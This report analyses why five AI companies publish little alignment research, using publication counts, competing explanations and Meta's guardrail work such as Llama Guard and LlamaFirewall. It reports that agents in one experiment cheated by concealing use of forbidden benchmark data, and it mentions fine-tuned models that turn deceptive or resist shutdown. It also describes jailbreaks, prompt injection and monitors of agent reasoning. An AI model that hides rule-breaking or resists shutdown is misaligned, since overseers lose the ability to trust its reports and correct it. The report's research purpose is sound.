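# Why Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral publish little alignment research

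## Two kinds of safety research and how much of each the companies publish

AI companies use the word "safety" for two different kinds of research. Trust-and-safety research is meant to keep a product from causing harm when people use it, by blocking abusive requests, resisting attacks and protecting private data. Alignment research is meant to make the underlying model do what its developers intended, and to detect when it doesn't.

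Critics often say that five large developers publish work on filters and attacks but little on whether people can keep a model's own goals and behaviour under control. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama and Muse models. Microsoft makes the small Phi models and has a long partnership with OpenAI. Amazon makes the Nova models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud business. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the chatbot Grok. Mistral is a French company known for open weights, meaning it releases a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or change the model on their own machines. Several researchers have counted company safety papers, and their counts only partly support the critics.

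### The question each kind asks

Trust-and-safety research is about how to stop harmful content, misuse and attacks in a deployed product. A typical subject is the guardrail, a component outside the main model that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a policy.

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. A customer's message goes first to a small classifier, trained on examples sorted under a written policy into categories such as threats, self-harm and requests for other customers' data. The classifier assigns the message a probability for each category. If any probability exceeds a threshold the bank has chosen, the software returns a stock refusal and the main model never receives the message. Otherwise the main model writes a reply, which the classifier also checks before the customer sees it. Research on such filters largely tries to reduce errors. A lower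 threshold catches more bad messages but also blocks more innocent ones, so researchers look for classifiers that reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, work in more languages, add less delay, and catch users who disguise what they want. None of this changes the main model. If that model has learned to mislead customers in polite sentences that break no written rule, the filter lets those sentences through.

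Alignment research is the study of whether a model pursues what its developers intend, and how they would find out if it did not. It includes interpretability (studying a model's internal computations to learn how it produces its outputs), scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) and tests for deception.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment that shows the difference. The researchers had AI agents try to train bad behaviours out of other models. One of the behaviours was deception, which the paper defines as a model stating something it privately knows to be false when under pressure. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a new one, wrote it up before seeing any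 results, and trained a small target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and sent the agent the scores. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The researchers scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, if training raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.5. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

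For all ten behaviours that Chen and colleagues studied, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven behaviours for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method also beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that were scored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases its score upwards. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, in some cases by concealing that they had used forbidden benchmark data, and excluded those runs. This approach requires a benchmark for the failure, so it does not cover the cases that worry alignment researchers most, where people cannot tell good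 behaviour from bad.

### Cases on the border

A paper with "alignment" in its title may contain either kind of research, or both. Chen and colleagues call all ten of their target behaviours alignment failures. These include deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). They also include jailbreaks, prompt injection, privacy violations and social bias, which many companies would assign to a trust-and-safety team.

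A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, for instance by wrapping a harmful request in a role-play. Work on resisting jailbreaks belongs with trust and safety, because the adversary is the user and the harm is misuse. There is also a reasonable case for counting it as alignment research. A model that drops its rules when a user rephrases a question is not reliably doing what its developers intended, and people would not want to depend on a more powerful model with the same flaw.

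Research on training a model to refuse is hard to classify, because the technique comes from alignment research but the purpose is usually product safety. Developers teach refusals much as they teach helpfulness, by showing the model good answers or rewarding the answers they prefer. A paper on making a model decline to write phishing emails is trust-and-safety research, while one on whether the same model follows its rules when it has evidence that nobody is watching is alignment research, even if the training code is nearly identical.

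Dangerous-capability evaluations fit neither kind of safety research well. They measure what a model can do when asked, such as help a novice produce a pathogen or break into a network, and provide little evidence about what it is inclined to do. They are relevant to catastrophic risk, which is the risk that AI causes mass harm through misuse or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Evaluations of a model's ability to evade its overseers come close to alignment research, but most others do not.

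Companies often run these evaluations under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI but not Mistral. A framework commits a company to testing and to some response, but not to research on how to align a model, so these four companies could have one and still publish almost no alignment work.

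Red teaming, which means attacking a model or product to find its failures before others do, can be either kind of safety research. It is trust-and-safety work when the team searches for prompts that produce bomb recipes, and alignment work when the team builds a situation in which a model could gain by lying to its supervisors.

Guardrail techniques can also be used to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI runs a monitoring model over its internal coding agents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The monitor reads an agent's whole conversation, including its written-out reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may conflict with the user's intent. It is built like the bank's filter, but the bank's filter looks mostly for misbehaviour by the customer.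 It is therefore more practical to sort papers by whose misbehaviour they address than by the technique they use.

### The Future of Life Institute's count

The most direct comparison of company output is the FLI count, which appears in the same index and covers publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch (2025), built the original collection, which runs to July 2025. Staff at the Future of Life Institute extended it to 31 May 2026 and added xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

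| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114 of the 127 publications, or 90 per cent. The Future of Life Institute counted research that could plausibly help to prevent large-scale harm, whether the harm comes from misaligned models or from people misusing them. Examples are interpretability, scalable oversight, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study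 them). The institute left out model cards (documents that describe a particular model), research on capabilities and papers on hallucination.

This rule covers more than alignment research, since a paper on biological misuse counts the same as a paper on deception. It leaves out trust-and-safety work such as better filters for insults or spam, which does nothing about extreme risks. The published totals do not separate alignment papers from the other papers they count. Meta's total of nine is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the number of alignment papers among its listed publications, and the true number may well be lower. The same applies to Anthropic's total of 46.

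The yearly figures are so small that a few judgement calls could change the trend. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) used an earlier version of the collection and listed 12 Anthropic publications for 2023, where the 2026 edition lists 7. OpenAI's figure for 2024 rose from 7 to 12 between the same editions. Both revisions changed the count by five, which is as many publications as Meta has in its best year on record. An error of that size could easily create or erase Meta's apparent dip in 2025 and recovery in 2026, but it could not hide a research programme comparable to Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

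In June 2025 the collection listed one Meta publication from that year, and a year later it still listed only one. Meanwhile, the count of 2025 publications rose from 9 to 20 for Anthropic, from 4 to 9 for Google DeepMind and from 3 to 9 for OpenAI. Either Meta published almost nothing of this kind in the second half of 2025 or the compilers missed it. The collection lists three Meta publications from the first five months of 2026, which is a faster pace than in any earlier year but still a small number.

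The count doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies based on their standing on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, their continued investment in frontier systems, and their region, and it included neither company. For Microsoft, a rough substitute is the scorecard that AI Lab Watch published in July 2025. In its "boosting safety research" category, Anthropic scored 68 per cent, Google DeepMind 56, OpenAI 37, Meta 28, Microsoft 15, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 0.

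Companies also earn points in this category for mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to models, so the percentages don't measure publications alone. DeepSeek has no publications in the FLI count but still scored 8 per cent, probably because it releases its model weights. Some of Meta's 28 per cent may also come from releasing weights. Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weightings as largely judgement calls. With those caveats, the scorecard puts Microsoft below Meta and far below the three leaders on research aimed at extreme risks. Neither comparison includes Amazon, so the claim that it publishes little alignment research has to rest on its own publications.

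### A larger survey that points the other way

A much broader study seems to contradict the complaint. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that corporate safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, and neglects what happens once products are in use. If that holds for each company, Meta and Microsoft are doing the alignment research their critics say they fail to do.

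The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They kept papers with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities, and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI. Searching these for words such as "safety", "privacy" and "alignment" roughly halved the set. An OpenAI language model then screened the titles and abstracts and removed about two thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 corporate and 795 academic.

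Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with a share of the paper proportional to its number of authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper. By this count, safety papers made up about 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI research and 12 per cent of the universities'.

The language model also put each safety paper into exactly one of eight categories. The right-hand column below compares those categories with the two kinds of research defined above. This comparison is not part of the study's scheme.

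| Category in Strauss and colleagues | What it holds | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Behaviour in line with human values and intent; helpfulness; deception; reward hacking | Alignment, along with ordinary product tuning |
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks, audits, robustness to minor changes | Either or neither |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach decisions | Mostly alignment |
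| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Autonomy, coordination, unintended consequences | Mostly alignment |
| Privacy and security | Attacks, data poisoning, misuse, theft of weights | Trust and safety |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Persuasion, addictiveness, sycophancy, misinformation | Mostly trust and safety |
| Ethics and bias | Systematic unfairness, harm to marginalised groups | Mostly trust and safety |
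| Policy and governance | Law, standards, disclosure | Neither |

A separate keyword search covered papers on high-stakes settings and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers and 6 per cent of the academic ones dealt with any of these. After adjustment for authorship, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53. The companies had 6 papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, and concluded that outside researchers need access to data from deployed systems because the companies that hold the data are not publishing on it.

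Much of the contradiction arises because the study combines the five companies' safety papers into one figure. Its tables break down the count by company only for generative AI papers as a whole.

| Company | Generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 |

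Google DeepMind supplies 63 per cent of the corporate papers. Together with OpenAI and Anthropic, it supplies 72 per cent of the papers and 80 per cent of the citations. Unless the safety papers follow a very different pattern, the "corporate" profile is mainly a profile of those three companies. This fits the citation counts for safety work, where each of the three has far more citations than any university in the study. Meta has only 64 papers in the pool over just over five years, which is implausibly few for a company with such a large research staff. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website.

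Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because Microsoft supplies almost a quarter of the papers. The study's categories also matter. Its "alignment" category includes making a system functional and helpful, so a paper on getting an office assistant to follow instructions can qualify, and "testing" includes ordinary performance benchmarks. A company can publish many papers in both categories without studying whether a model might deceive its developers. The "deployment harms" category also differs from trust-and-safety research. A company might publish on jailbreak defences every month and never study whether its chatbot gives bad medical advice or makes users dependent on it.

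The finding of only four papers on moderation and filtering is harder to dismiss. If Meta and Microsoft were publishing a lot of guardrail research, a search of this size should have found more of it. Some papers may be missing because the sample excludes Meta's website and ends in March 2025, and some may be filed under privacy and security. The study also leaves out Amazon, whose cloud business gives it an obvious interest in guardrails. Even so, at least for papers published up to early 2025, the finding counts against the strongest version of the complaint, which is that large numbers of papers on filters have replaced alignment research.

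### What a count of papers misses

Counting papers gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a method that changes the field. Citations help a little, but they measure attention, and a few papers dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues used a dataset that omits the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. They put that paper's citations at about 13,000, more than they record for all of Microsoft's generative AI papers combined.

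Differences in company size make these counts hard to compare. Nine publications is very low for Meta, which employs far more people than Anthropic, while zero is less surprising for Mistral, a small company with few researchers to spare. A company's total research output does not predict its safety output very well either. Google DeepMind published fifteen times as many generative AI papers as OpenAI in one dataset, but only 40 safety publications to OpenAI's 28 in the other.

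Joint authorship is another source of error. Splitting credit among co-authors reduces the larger survey's count of corporate safety papers from 383 to 255. Stein-Perlman's collection mostly leaves out work that companies did with outside researchers, so it undercounts companies whose staff often write with academics. Counting by affiliation also excludes from xAI's total the papers of Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher who advises the company but, as the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025, does not formally publish for it.

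Much safety work is never published as a paper. Anthropic puts many short alignment studies on a research blog, and anyone counting publications has to decide which are substantial enough to include. System cards, the long documents that developers release with new models, can contain original tests for deception or sabotage, but the FLI count excludes all model cards. A company that moves its alignment testing into release documents may therefore appear to have stopped doing it. This matters for Meta, which issued a safety and preparedness report with its Muse Spark model in 2026 and now says it has an alignment team.

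Companies also keep some work to themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice because it relies on public information. Its survey of companies fills some of the gaps. Meta answered it in 2026, but xAI and Mistral did not. Competition may also lead companies that do a lot of research to publish less of it. Strauss and colleagues point to a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published output between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be deliberately holding work back.

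Finally, a company can make other people's alignment research possible without writing any. The experiment by Chen and colleagues used target models from two of the five companies for four of its ten behaviours: Meta's Llama for power seeking and hallucination, and Microsoft's Phi for jailbreaks and privacy violations. Researchers connected with Anthropic could retrain those models because Meta and Microsoft had released the weights. This is a real contribution that a count of publications leaves out, though other people still have to choose the research questions and do most of the work.

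### One kind in place of the other, or little of either

The complaint about the five companies treats two situations as one. In one, a company has an active research organisation that publishes on filters, attacks and red teaming but little on alignment. Microsoft is the clearest candidate, with hundreds of generative AI papers and a low score for research on extreme risks. Amazon may be another, but none of these comparisons covers it. Meta fits less well, because its nine publications probably include some alignment research and its output increased in 2026.

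xAI and Mistral look different. Their zeros come from a list that accepts work on misuse as well as misalignment, so a company that had merely preferred misuse to alignment could still have appeared on it, with a paper on unlearning, say, or on testing for help with biological weapons. The zeros do not exclude papers on everyday content moderation, which the list would not have picked up. They do make it unlikely that either company has swapped one kind of extreme-risk research for the other.

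An explanation for Microsoft has to account for why a company with plenty of researchers would have them work on guardrails. For Mistral and xAI, it may be enough to explain why they publish hardly any safety research.

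## The proposed explanations and what each one predicts

The usual explanations for why a company publishes little alignment research are that its leaders think catastrophe is remote, its customers pay for guardrails, it believes in open weights, or it has no alignment team. All of these can be true of the same company, so listing its features can't show which of them matters. Writing out each explanation as a series of steps makes it testable, because evidence can then count against a particular step.

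### Leaders who think catastrophe is remote

Executives who think mass harm from AI is far-fetched see no reason to give staff or computing time to research on it. Researchers who want to do that work go elsewhere, and the company publishes nothing on the subject. The Future of Life Institute complains that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk.

Some general evidence suggests that what top managers focus on affects what a company produces. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searched 2,452 earnings-call transcripts from large American companies for vocabulary about responsible AI. Companies whose managers focused more on the subject had more patents, and more influential ones. But the study measured patents rather than safety papers, and managers who focus on responsible AI may simply run more inventive companies.

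This explanation assumes that leaders' opinions determine which topics researchers choose, which is doubtful. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anybody works on, because researchers work on what they want to. If other companies operate the same way, leaders influence research mainly through hiring. Leaders' speeches are also a poor guide to their spending. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behavior.

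A leader who dismisses catastrophic risk has as little reason to fund research on AI-assisted bioweapons as research on deceptive models. This explanation therefore predicts little research on either, but the usual amount of work on spam and insults. It would not easily explain a company that does plenty of research on biological misuse and none on alignment, unless a law or the company's own frontier safety framework required the misuse research.

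### Customers who pay for guardrails

A bank that buys a chatbot through a cloud provider wants assurance that the chatbot won't insult customers or leak their data, so the provider sells it a guardrail. The team that builds the guardrail needs better classifiers and brings problems and data to the provider's researchers. They write papers about the results, which help persuade other banks to buy. Nobody involved asks for a paper on whether the underlying model would deceive its developers.

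This explains the guardrail papers better than the shortage of alignment papers, since a large company could publish both. Explaining the shortage also requires assuming that guardrail work uses up the available researchers, or that managers approve only projects that a product team wants.

Some alignment research also has commercial value. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and turned out to make models much more helpful. Commercial pressure should therefore mainly hold back alignment research whose benefits are distant or uncertain. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies also have a commercial incentive not to research or publicise results that could hurt their products' sales or bring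 regulation.

Evidence from a wider group of companies counts somewhat against this explanation. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) finds that most AI companies have limited or no engagement in research on the ethical, social and legal dimensions of AI, which overlaps only partly with either kind of safety research. Patents rarely cite the work that does exist, which is surprising if that work grows out of products. Patents are an imperfect test, though, because a company can put a classifier into a product without patenting anything.

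### A belief in open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't control what people do with them. Arb Research notes that simple fine-tuning (a small amount of further training) easily removes a model's learned refusals. A developer may therefore decide that safety depends on whoever runs the model, and publish filters and tests for them to use. It may also treat openness as a safety measure, reasoning that thousands of outsiders can inspect the model and find its faults.

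The argument works for misuse but not for alignment. If a model picks up a tendency to deceive during training, every copy has it, including those run by careful users who never modify the weights. The developer can't recall those copies, so it has more reason than a closed developer to look for the problem before release. Research on making safeguards hard to remove also suits open developers especially well. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A developer that believes in open weights and worries about misuse should want to publish such research.

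Developers that release their models' weights don't always disclose much else about them, which weakens the claim that openness takes the place of safety research. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers that release weights scored higher on average than the eight that don't, but Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all in the bottom half. When a developer releases weights but says little about how it made the model, outsiders can still experiment on it, but they have to work out for themselves what the developer already knows.

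### The missing alignment team

A company that regularly publishes alignment research almost certainly employs people to do it, and such people usually publish something. Saying that a company has no alignment team therefore adds little to saying that it has no alignment papers. It doesn't explain why nobody formed a team, and the reason may be one of the explanations above.

A shortage of experienced alignment researchers could help explain why these companies publish little, if those researchers prefer to join labs that already employ others. They want colleagues who can criticise their experiments, so a lab that hired several of them early finds the next hire easier, while a company with none has to persuade someone to work alone. On this account, a company could remain without a team for years after its leaders became willing to pay for one.

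John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this kind of reason when he left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to work alongside people deeply engaged with alignment, and that a lack of support for such research at OpenAI was not why he left, Fortune (2025) reported. The move reunited him with Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team. OpenAI had disbanded that team after several of its researchers left, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. This is only Schulman's own account, and he had left Anthropic by February 2025, but it does show that colleagues can draw a senior researcher away from a lab that already supports his work.

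Researchers can also change a company from within. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) compared the responsible-AI principles of more than 8,700 firms with their job postings, publications and patents. They concluded that competition for AI scientists, who tend to favour responsible practices, pushes firms to adopt such principles. This makes the lack of an alignment team more puzzling at companies that compete hard for AI scientists. But a statement of principles costs far less than a research group, so firms may use the statement to attract candidates without funding the group.

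### Partners, late starts and unpublished work

Three other explanations don't assume that anyone is dismissive or commercially minded. One is that a company may rely on a partner to train the main model and do the alignment research. The company's own research would then naturally focus on guardrails for the product it builds around the model. Arb Research described Microsoft in 2025 as doing further training on top of OpenAI's GPT-5, which would fit this explanation.

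A company may also publish little alignment research because it reached the frontier late, or not at all. Its researchers are busy catching up, and losing control of a model seems a less pressing worry when the model is far behind the best. Arb Research put Amazon's Nova Pro about two years behind. A company that is behind could still do such research, since Chen and colleagues ran their 2026 alignment experiments on small models that anyone could download.

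Finally, a company may do alignment research and keep it private. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it helps competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Publishing research on resisting attacks can help attackers. Staff may also not want to write a paper.

These reasons for secrecy apply more to some kinds of safety research than to others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, but think some work on defending models against attackers is safer to keep private. A secretive company should therefore hold back some of its defence research and still publish on interpretability. This makes secrecy a poor explanation for a company that publishes on filters but not on alignment. It is more plausible for a company that publishes almost no safety research of any kind.

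### What would tell the explanations apart

Comparing only five companies is not enough to tell seven explanations apart. Changes within a single company are more informative, particularly a product launch, a new leader, a new team or a decision to stop releasing weights.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders think catastrophe is remote | The company does little research on alignment or on catastrophic misuse. Both increase within a year or two of a more worried leader taking over. | Alignment research grows under a dismissive leader, or a worried leader funds none for years. |
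| Customers pay for guardrails | Trust-and-safety papers cluster around product launches and deal with features on sale. Any alignment papers concern methods that also improve the product. | The company publishes a steady run of alignment papers with no commercial use, or sells guardrails and publishes nothing about them. |
| Belief in open weights | The company publishes filters and tests for others to run. After it closes its models, it begins to publish on how they behave. | The company closes its models and its mix of research stays the same. |
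| Alignment researchers join labs that employ others | Output stays near zero until a few experienced people arrive together, then rises. Most of them come from a handful of labs. | Existing staff build a productive alignment team without outside recruits. |
| Reliance on a partner | Alignment papers begin when the company trains its own leading models. Some earlier ones have co-authors at the partner. | The company trains its own leading models for years and publishes no alignment research. |
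| Late arrival at the frontier | Alignment papers increase as the company's models catch up, whoever is in charge. | The company catches up and publishes nothing, or publishes a lot while far behind. |
| Work done but not published | Job adverts, system cards or former staff describe alignment research. Later papers report old experiments. | Nobody at the company has such a job, and former staff describe no such work. |

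A paper takes months to write, so one that appears a few weeks after a new chief executive arrives almost certainly began under the old one. Meta publishes so few alignment papers that one or two more after some event would be weak evidence that the event caused them.

### An invented company

All four of the usual explanations can fit the same company. Suppose Larkfield runs a cloud business, releases the weights of its models and has a chief executive who calls AI catastrophe science fiction. It trains its own models, which are about a year behind the best, and has no alignment team. In its first two years, it publishes 20 trust-and-safety papers and no alignment papers.

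Fourteen of the 20 papers appeared within six months of the launch of Larkfield's guardrail service, and they describe attacks that the service blocks. The customer explanation accounts well for those 14, but it doesn't yet explain why a company with that many researchers wrote nothing on alignment.

At the start of year three, Larkfield stops releasing weights. It publishes ten more trust-and-safety papers that year and still none on alignment. This counts against the open-weights explanation, though only moderately, because researchers may need more than a year to change direction.

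A new chief executive takes over at the start of year four. She thinks loss of control is a serious danger and sets aside money for an alignment team. For twelve months every experienced candidate turns Larkfield down, and most say they would have nobody to work with. Then a well-known researcher joins with five former colleagues, and in year five the group publishes six alignment papers. Larkfield's guardrail researchers keep producing ten papers a year, so guardrail work was not crowding out alignment work.

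The new leader's views mattered because her budget paid for the team. But no papers appeared for a year, as one would expect if alignment researchers prefer to join others in their field. In this case the two explanations describe successive steps in the same process. If the six researchers had instead arrived through a takeover under the old chief executive, and had published just as much, his opinions would look unimportant. If their first papers had reported experiments that Larkfield ran in year two, that would show the company had been doing alignment research all along.

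If Larkfield's models had also caught up with the best in year five, the late-arrival explanation would have predicted the same increase in papers. To tell which explanation was right, an investigator would need to know why the researchers accepted the offer, and couldn't learn that from the publication record.

### An earlier attempt to predict research from incentives

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the fullest earlier attempt to identify the safety research that companies have reason to do. They studied Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI but none of the five companies in this report, although they note that Meta and Microsoft would have qualified for inclusion on some criteria.

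The researchers collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were relevant to developing AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if one of the three companies published it on its website or employed its first author. They found further papers by searching titles for safety terms. They then read titles and abstracts and put each paper in the category that fit best. The resulting 80 papers fell into nine of the 11 categories.

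| Category | Papers | What Delaney and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Continued attention |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Continued attention |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Continued attention |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Continued attention |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Neglect |
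| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Neglect |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Neglect |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Some increase |

The totals depend heavily on the search. An earlier version included only 61 papers because a fault in the code caused it to miss relevant ones. IAPS's online summary of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives that figure. The researchers expected companies to neglect the same three categories in both versions.

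Delaney and colleagues based the forecast on whether each category would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback helps in all three ways. It stops chatbots from offending people, helps them avoid illegal content and makes them better at following requests. Robustness also has obvious commercial value. The researchers cite Microsoft's embarrassment when its Bing chatbot threatened users under the name "Sydney".

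Companies have little incentive of any kind to research model organisms. News that a company has deliberately built a deceptive model may alarm the public. The results could strengthen the case for regulation, and could make the company more likely to lose a negligence case by showing that it knew how its products might be unsafe. The models involved are also too simple to teach the company much about improving its products. Companies also have little reason to work on multi-agent safety, because it may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together. Safety by design would take years and might mean abandoning methods that already work.

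The analysis leaves out leaders' beliefs, although Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that concern about large-scale risks helped motivate the founding of all three companies. They excluded values because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice between research categories, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise. That is reasonable for predicting which topics companies will choose, but it makes the analysis less useful for explaining why one company publishes more than another, since Meta and Microsoft also care about reputation, regulation and useful products. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in the sample, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its particular values and history may be the reason.

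### How the forecast has fared

Later work supports several of the expected increases. Arb Research's 2025 review lists researchers from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those building detectors for deceptive models, work that falls under honest AI. OpenAI monitors its own coding agents, which is a form of control, though running such a monitor is not the same as publishing research on it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), Google DeepMind published a detailed technical report on the safety of artificial general intelligence in April 2025 and broadened the misalignment section of its safety framework that September. Delaney and colleagues also expected AI systems to do more of the safety research, and agents did such research in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

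The prediction about model organisms looks weakest. Arb Research describes the study of "emergent misalignment" as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. Researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and find that it becomes deceptive or resists being shut down in unrelated situations. Such a model fits Delaney and colleagues' definition of a model organism. But they expected only that companies would find the work unattractive, that Anthropic might continue anyway, and that progress could be slow without help from governments, philanthropists or universities. A surge that came largely from outside the companies would be consistent with that.

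The FLI count doesn't break its totals down by research area, so it can't settle the question for multi-agent safety or safety by design. Even the original count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was misleading, because DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents, and the search missed some of its relevant papers. Their titles lacked the right words or their first authors worked elsewhere.

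## Meta's guardrail research and its newer alignment team

Changes in Meta's safety publications between 2023 and 2026 provide a test of several of the explanations. While Llama was its main line of models, Meta released their weights and published filters and security tests for the developers who ran them. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, and published a report of more than 150 pages that includes tests for deception and for evading monitors. By then its best-known sceptic about AI catastrophe had left, and Meta had a group with "alignment" in its name.

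### Filters and tests for developers who used Llama

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a guardrail that developers can run alongside a chatbot. Inan, Upasani and colleagues built it by further training the smallest Llama 2 model on about 14,000 prompts and replies that Meta's red team had labelled (*Llama Guard*, 2023).

A developer gives the classifier an instruction, a list of hazard categories with descriptions, the conversation, and whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply. The classifier returns "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it adds the codes of the categories the text violates. The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. Because the list is part of the prompt, a developer can swap in a different one without retraining the model. The developer can also use the probability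 that the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it.

Inan and colleagues measured average precision, which is higher when a filter catches more bad messages with fewer false alarms. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 out of 1 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. That test favoured Llama Guard, since OpenAI had designed its service around different categories. On a test set that OpenAI had published, the scores were almost level, with Llama Guard at 0.847 and OpenAI's service at 0.856.

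In the same month, Meta released CyberSecEval, a set of security tests for language models. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues had models write code and then scanned it with software that recognises known security flaws. On average, 30 per cent of the code suggestions were vulnerable. The researchers also asked the models to help with cyberattacks and used a second language model to judge the replies. The models complied 53 per cent of the time.

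The second version, in April 2024, added tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. Between 26 and 41 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. For the third version, that summer, 62 Meta staff volunteers tried to break into a simulated network with and without help from the largest Llama 3 model. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from the model.

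LlamaFirewall followed in spring 2025, when companies were starting to let models act as agents that browse, write code and use other software. It combines a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, a scanner for insecure code, and AlignmentCheck, a language model that reads an agent's written reasoning as it works and flags steps that no longer serve the user's request. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hidden instructions planted in the material. Together, the classifier and AlignmentCheck cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6 per cent to under 2 per cent. The share of legitimate tasks the agent completed also fell, from about 48 per cent to 43.

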